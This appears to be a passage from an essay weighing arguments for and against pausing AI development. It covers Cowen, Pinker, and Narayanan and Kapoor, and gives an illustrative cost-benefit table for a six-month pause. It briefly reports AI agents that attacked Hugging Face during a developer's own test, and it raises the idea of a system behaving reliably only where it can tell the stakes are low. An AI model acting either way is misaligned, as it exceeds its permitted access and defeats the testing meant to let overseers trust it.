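Neither reply fully answers Cowen's point about stasis. Even if the risk is 33%, a pause makes sense only if it reduces that risk, and Cowen thought a pause would mostly help China. Mowshowitz answered that a race with China doesn't affect how dangerous the technology is, and that people who doubt a plane is safe should work on airline safety before they board. That is fair, but it assumes there is time to work on safety first.

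Cowen shifted the burden of proof to people worried about AI when he discussed the subject on Russ Roberts' podcast EconTalk that May. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that they needed a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain danger. A right-leaning libertarian might well sympathise with the second complaint. But McArdle is not known to have commented on the exchange, and her remarks about house prices would fit Alexander's side at least as well.

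### The sceptics' best case

Other writers have given more specific reasons for doubting AI catastrophe. None of those discussed below was responding to McArdle.

In *The End of Doom* (2015), Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of *Reason*, goes through the long history of failed predictions of famine and exhausted resources. The best known is Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. But farmers adopted better seeds, and food production grew faster than the population.

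This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, including that AI will kill everyone. But Ehrlich was wrong largely because people had time to respond. Food became scarcer in some places, prices went up, and plant breeders and farmers tried things until something worked. This is the kind of trial and error McArdle has in mind, and Yudkowsky claims it won't be possible with AI. Some other warnings look exaggerated in hindsight partly because people acted on them, as governments did when they banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

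In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues against the idea that a superintelligence would want power. He says people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because evolution happened to give humans both, and that engineers can build intelligence without that drive. He also finds it odd to imagine a system clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand what its makers meant, and he expects engineers to test such a system before giving it control of anything important.

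Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't imply a lust for power, but Hinton's worry about subgoals doesn't require such a lust, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require the system to misunderstand its makers. Pinker's argument from testing is better, though it is somewhat weaker now than when he made it, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, probably make the most developed case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Even if invention is very fast, adoption depends on institutions, which change slowly. Businesses also have good reasons not to hand important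 decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable in less important ones. This gives society many chances to notice faults, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to accidents than restrict who can build AI.

If they are right about this, McArdle's approach to failure applies to AI with few changes. Electricity killed people, and engineers responded with fuses, insulation and building codes. But slow adoption protects people only from systems that can't do harm until somebody adopts them. A hospital may take ten years to let AI prescribe drugs, but an AI company can use its newest model for its own research on the day it is ready. The July attack started inside a developer's own evaluation, and the caution of ordinary businesses did not prevent it. A good record in unimportant jobs is also weaker evidence if the system can tell which jobs are important.

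### What a six-month pause might cost

If someone accepts that extinction is possible and that AI will do a great deal of good, whether they should support a pause depends partly on arithmetic. The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen to make the method clear, and none are McArdle's.

Suppose advanced AI would bring benefits, such as new medicines, equivalent to saving 5 million lives a year. If a six-month pause delayed all of those benefits by six months, it would lose the equivalent of 2.5 million lives. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the pause breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 2.5 million divided by 8 billion, which is one in 3,200, or about 0.03 percentage points.

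The case for a pause depends on how much the pause changes the risk, not on how large the risk is, so even a threshold this low doesn't settle the matter. The table lists four people who all use this method.

| What the person assumes | Expected lives saved by lower extinction risk | Lives lost to delay | Net effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(doom) is 1%, and the pause removes a tenth of it | 8 million | 2.5 million | 5.5 million saved |
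| p(doom) is 50%, and the pause changes nothing | 0 | 2.5 million | 2.5 million lost |
| p(doom) is 10%, and the pause adds 0.1 points by helping a less careful rival | −8 million | 2.5 million | 10.5 million lost |
| p(doom) is 10%, the pause removes 0.1 points, and AI's benefits are worth 50 million lives a year | 8 million | 25 million | 17 million lost |

Only the person least worried about AI should support the pause. The second person thinks extinction is as likely as not but should still oppose the pause, perhaps because six months is too short to learn anything useful. The third shares Cowen's worry about China. The fourth expects AI to prevent most of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, so any delay would mean a great many more deaths.

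The threshold also depends on whom and what we count. If AI would mostly give old people ten more years, while extinction would take forty years from the average person, then counting years of life instead of lives cuts the threshold to a quarter, or about 0.008 points. Counting future generations would lower it much further. The estimate of 2.5 million lives lost may also be too high for the pause the 2023 letter requested, since the labs could have kept selling and improving their existing systems. On the original assumptions, a ten-year halt would mean 50 million lives lost and would have to cut the risk by about 0.6 points to be justified. Yudkowsky would consider that trade well worth making.

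Economists have done more elaborate versions of this calculation. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, compares scenarios of growth and extinction and defines p(doom) as the chance of extinction once superintelligent AI has arrived. The newsletter Faster, Please! gave "Full stop. Shut it down." as its own reading of the paper, though it usually argues for faster technological progress.

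How much safer a six-month pause would make anyone matters most here, and it can't be calculated from a formula. It depends on whether researchers would find something useful in that time and whether rival labs and governments would really stop. Two people could agree with everything McArdle has written about risk and still estimate this benefit differently.
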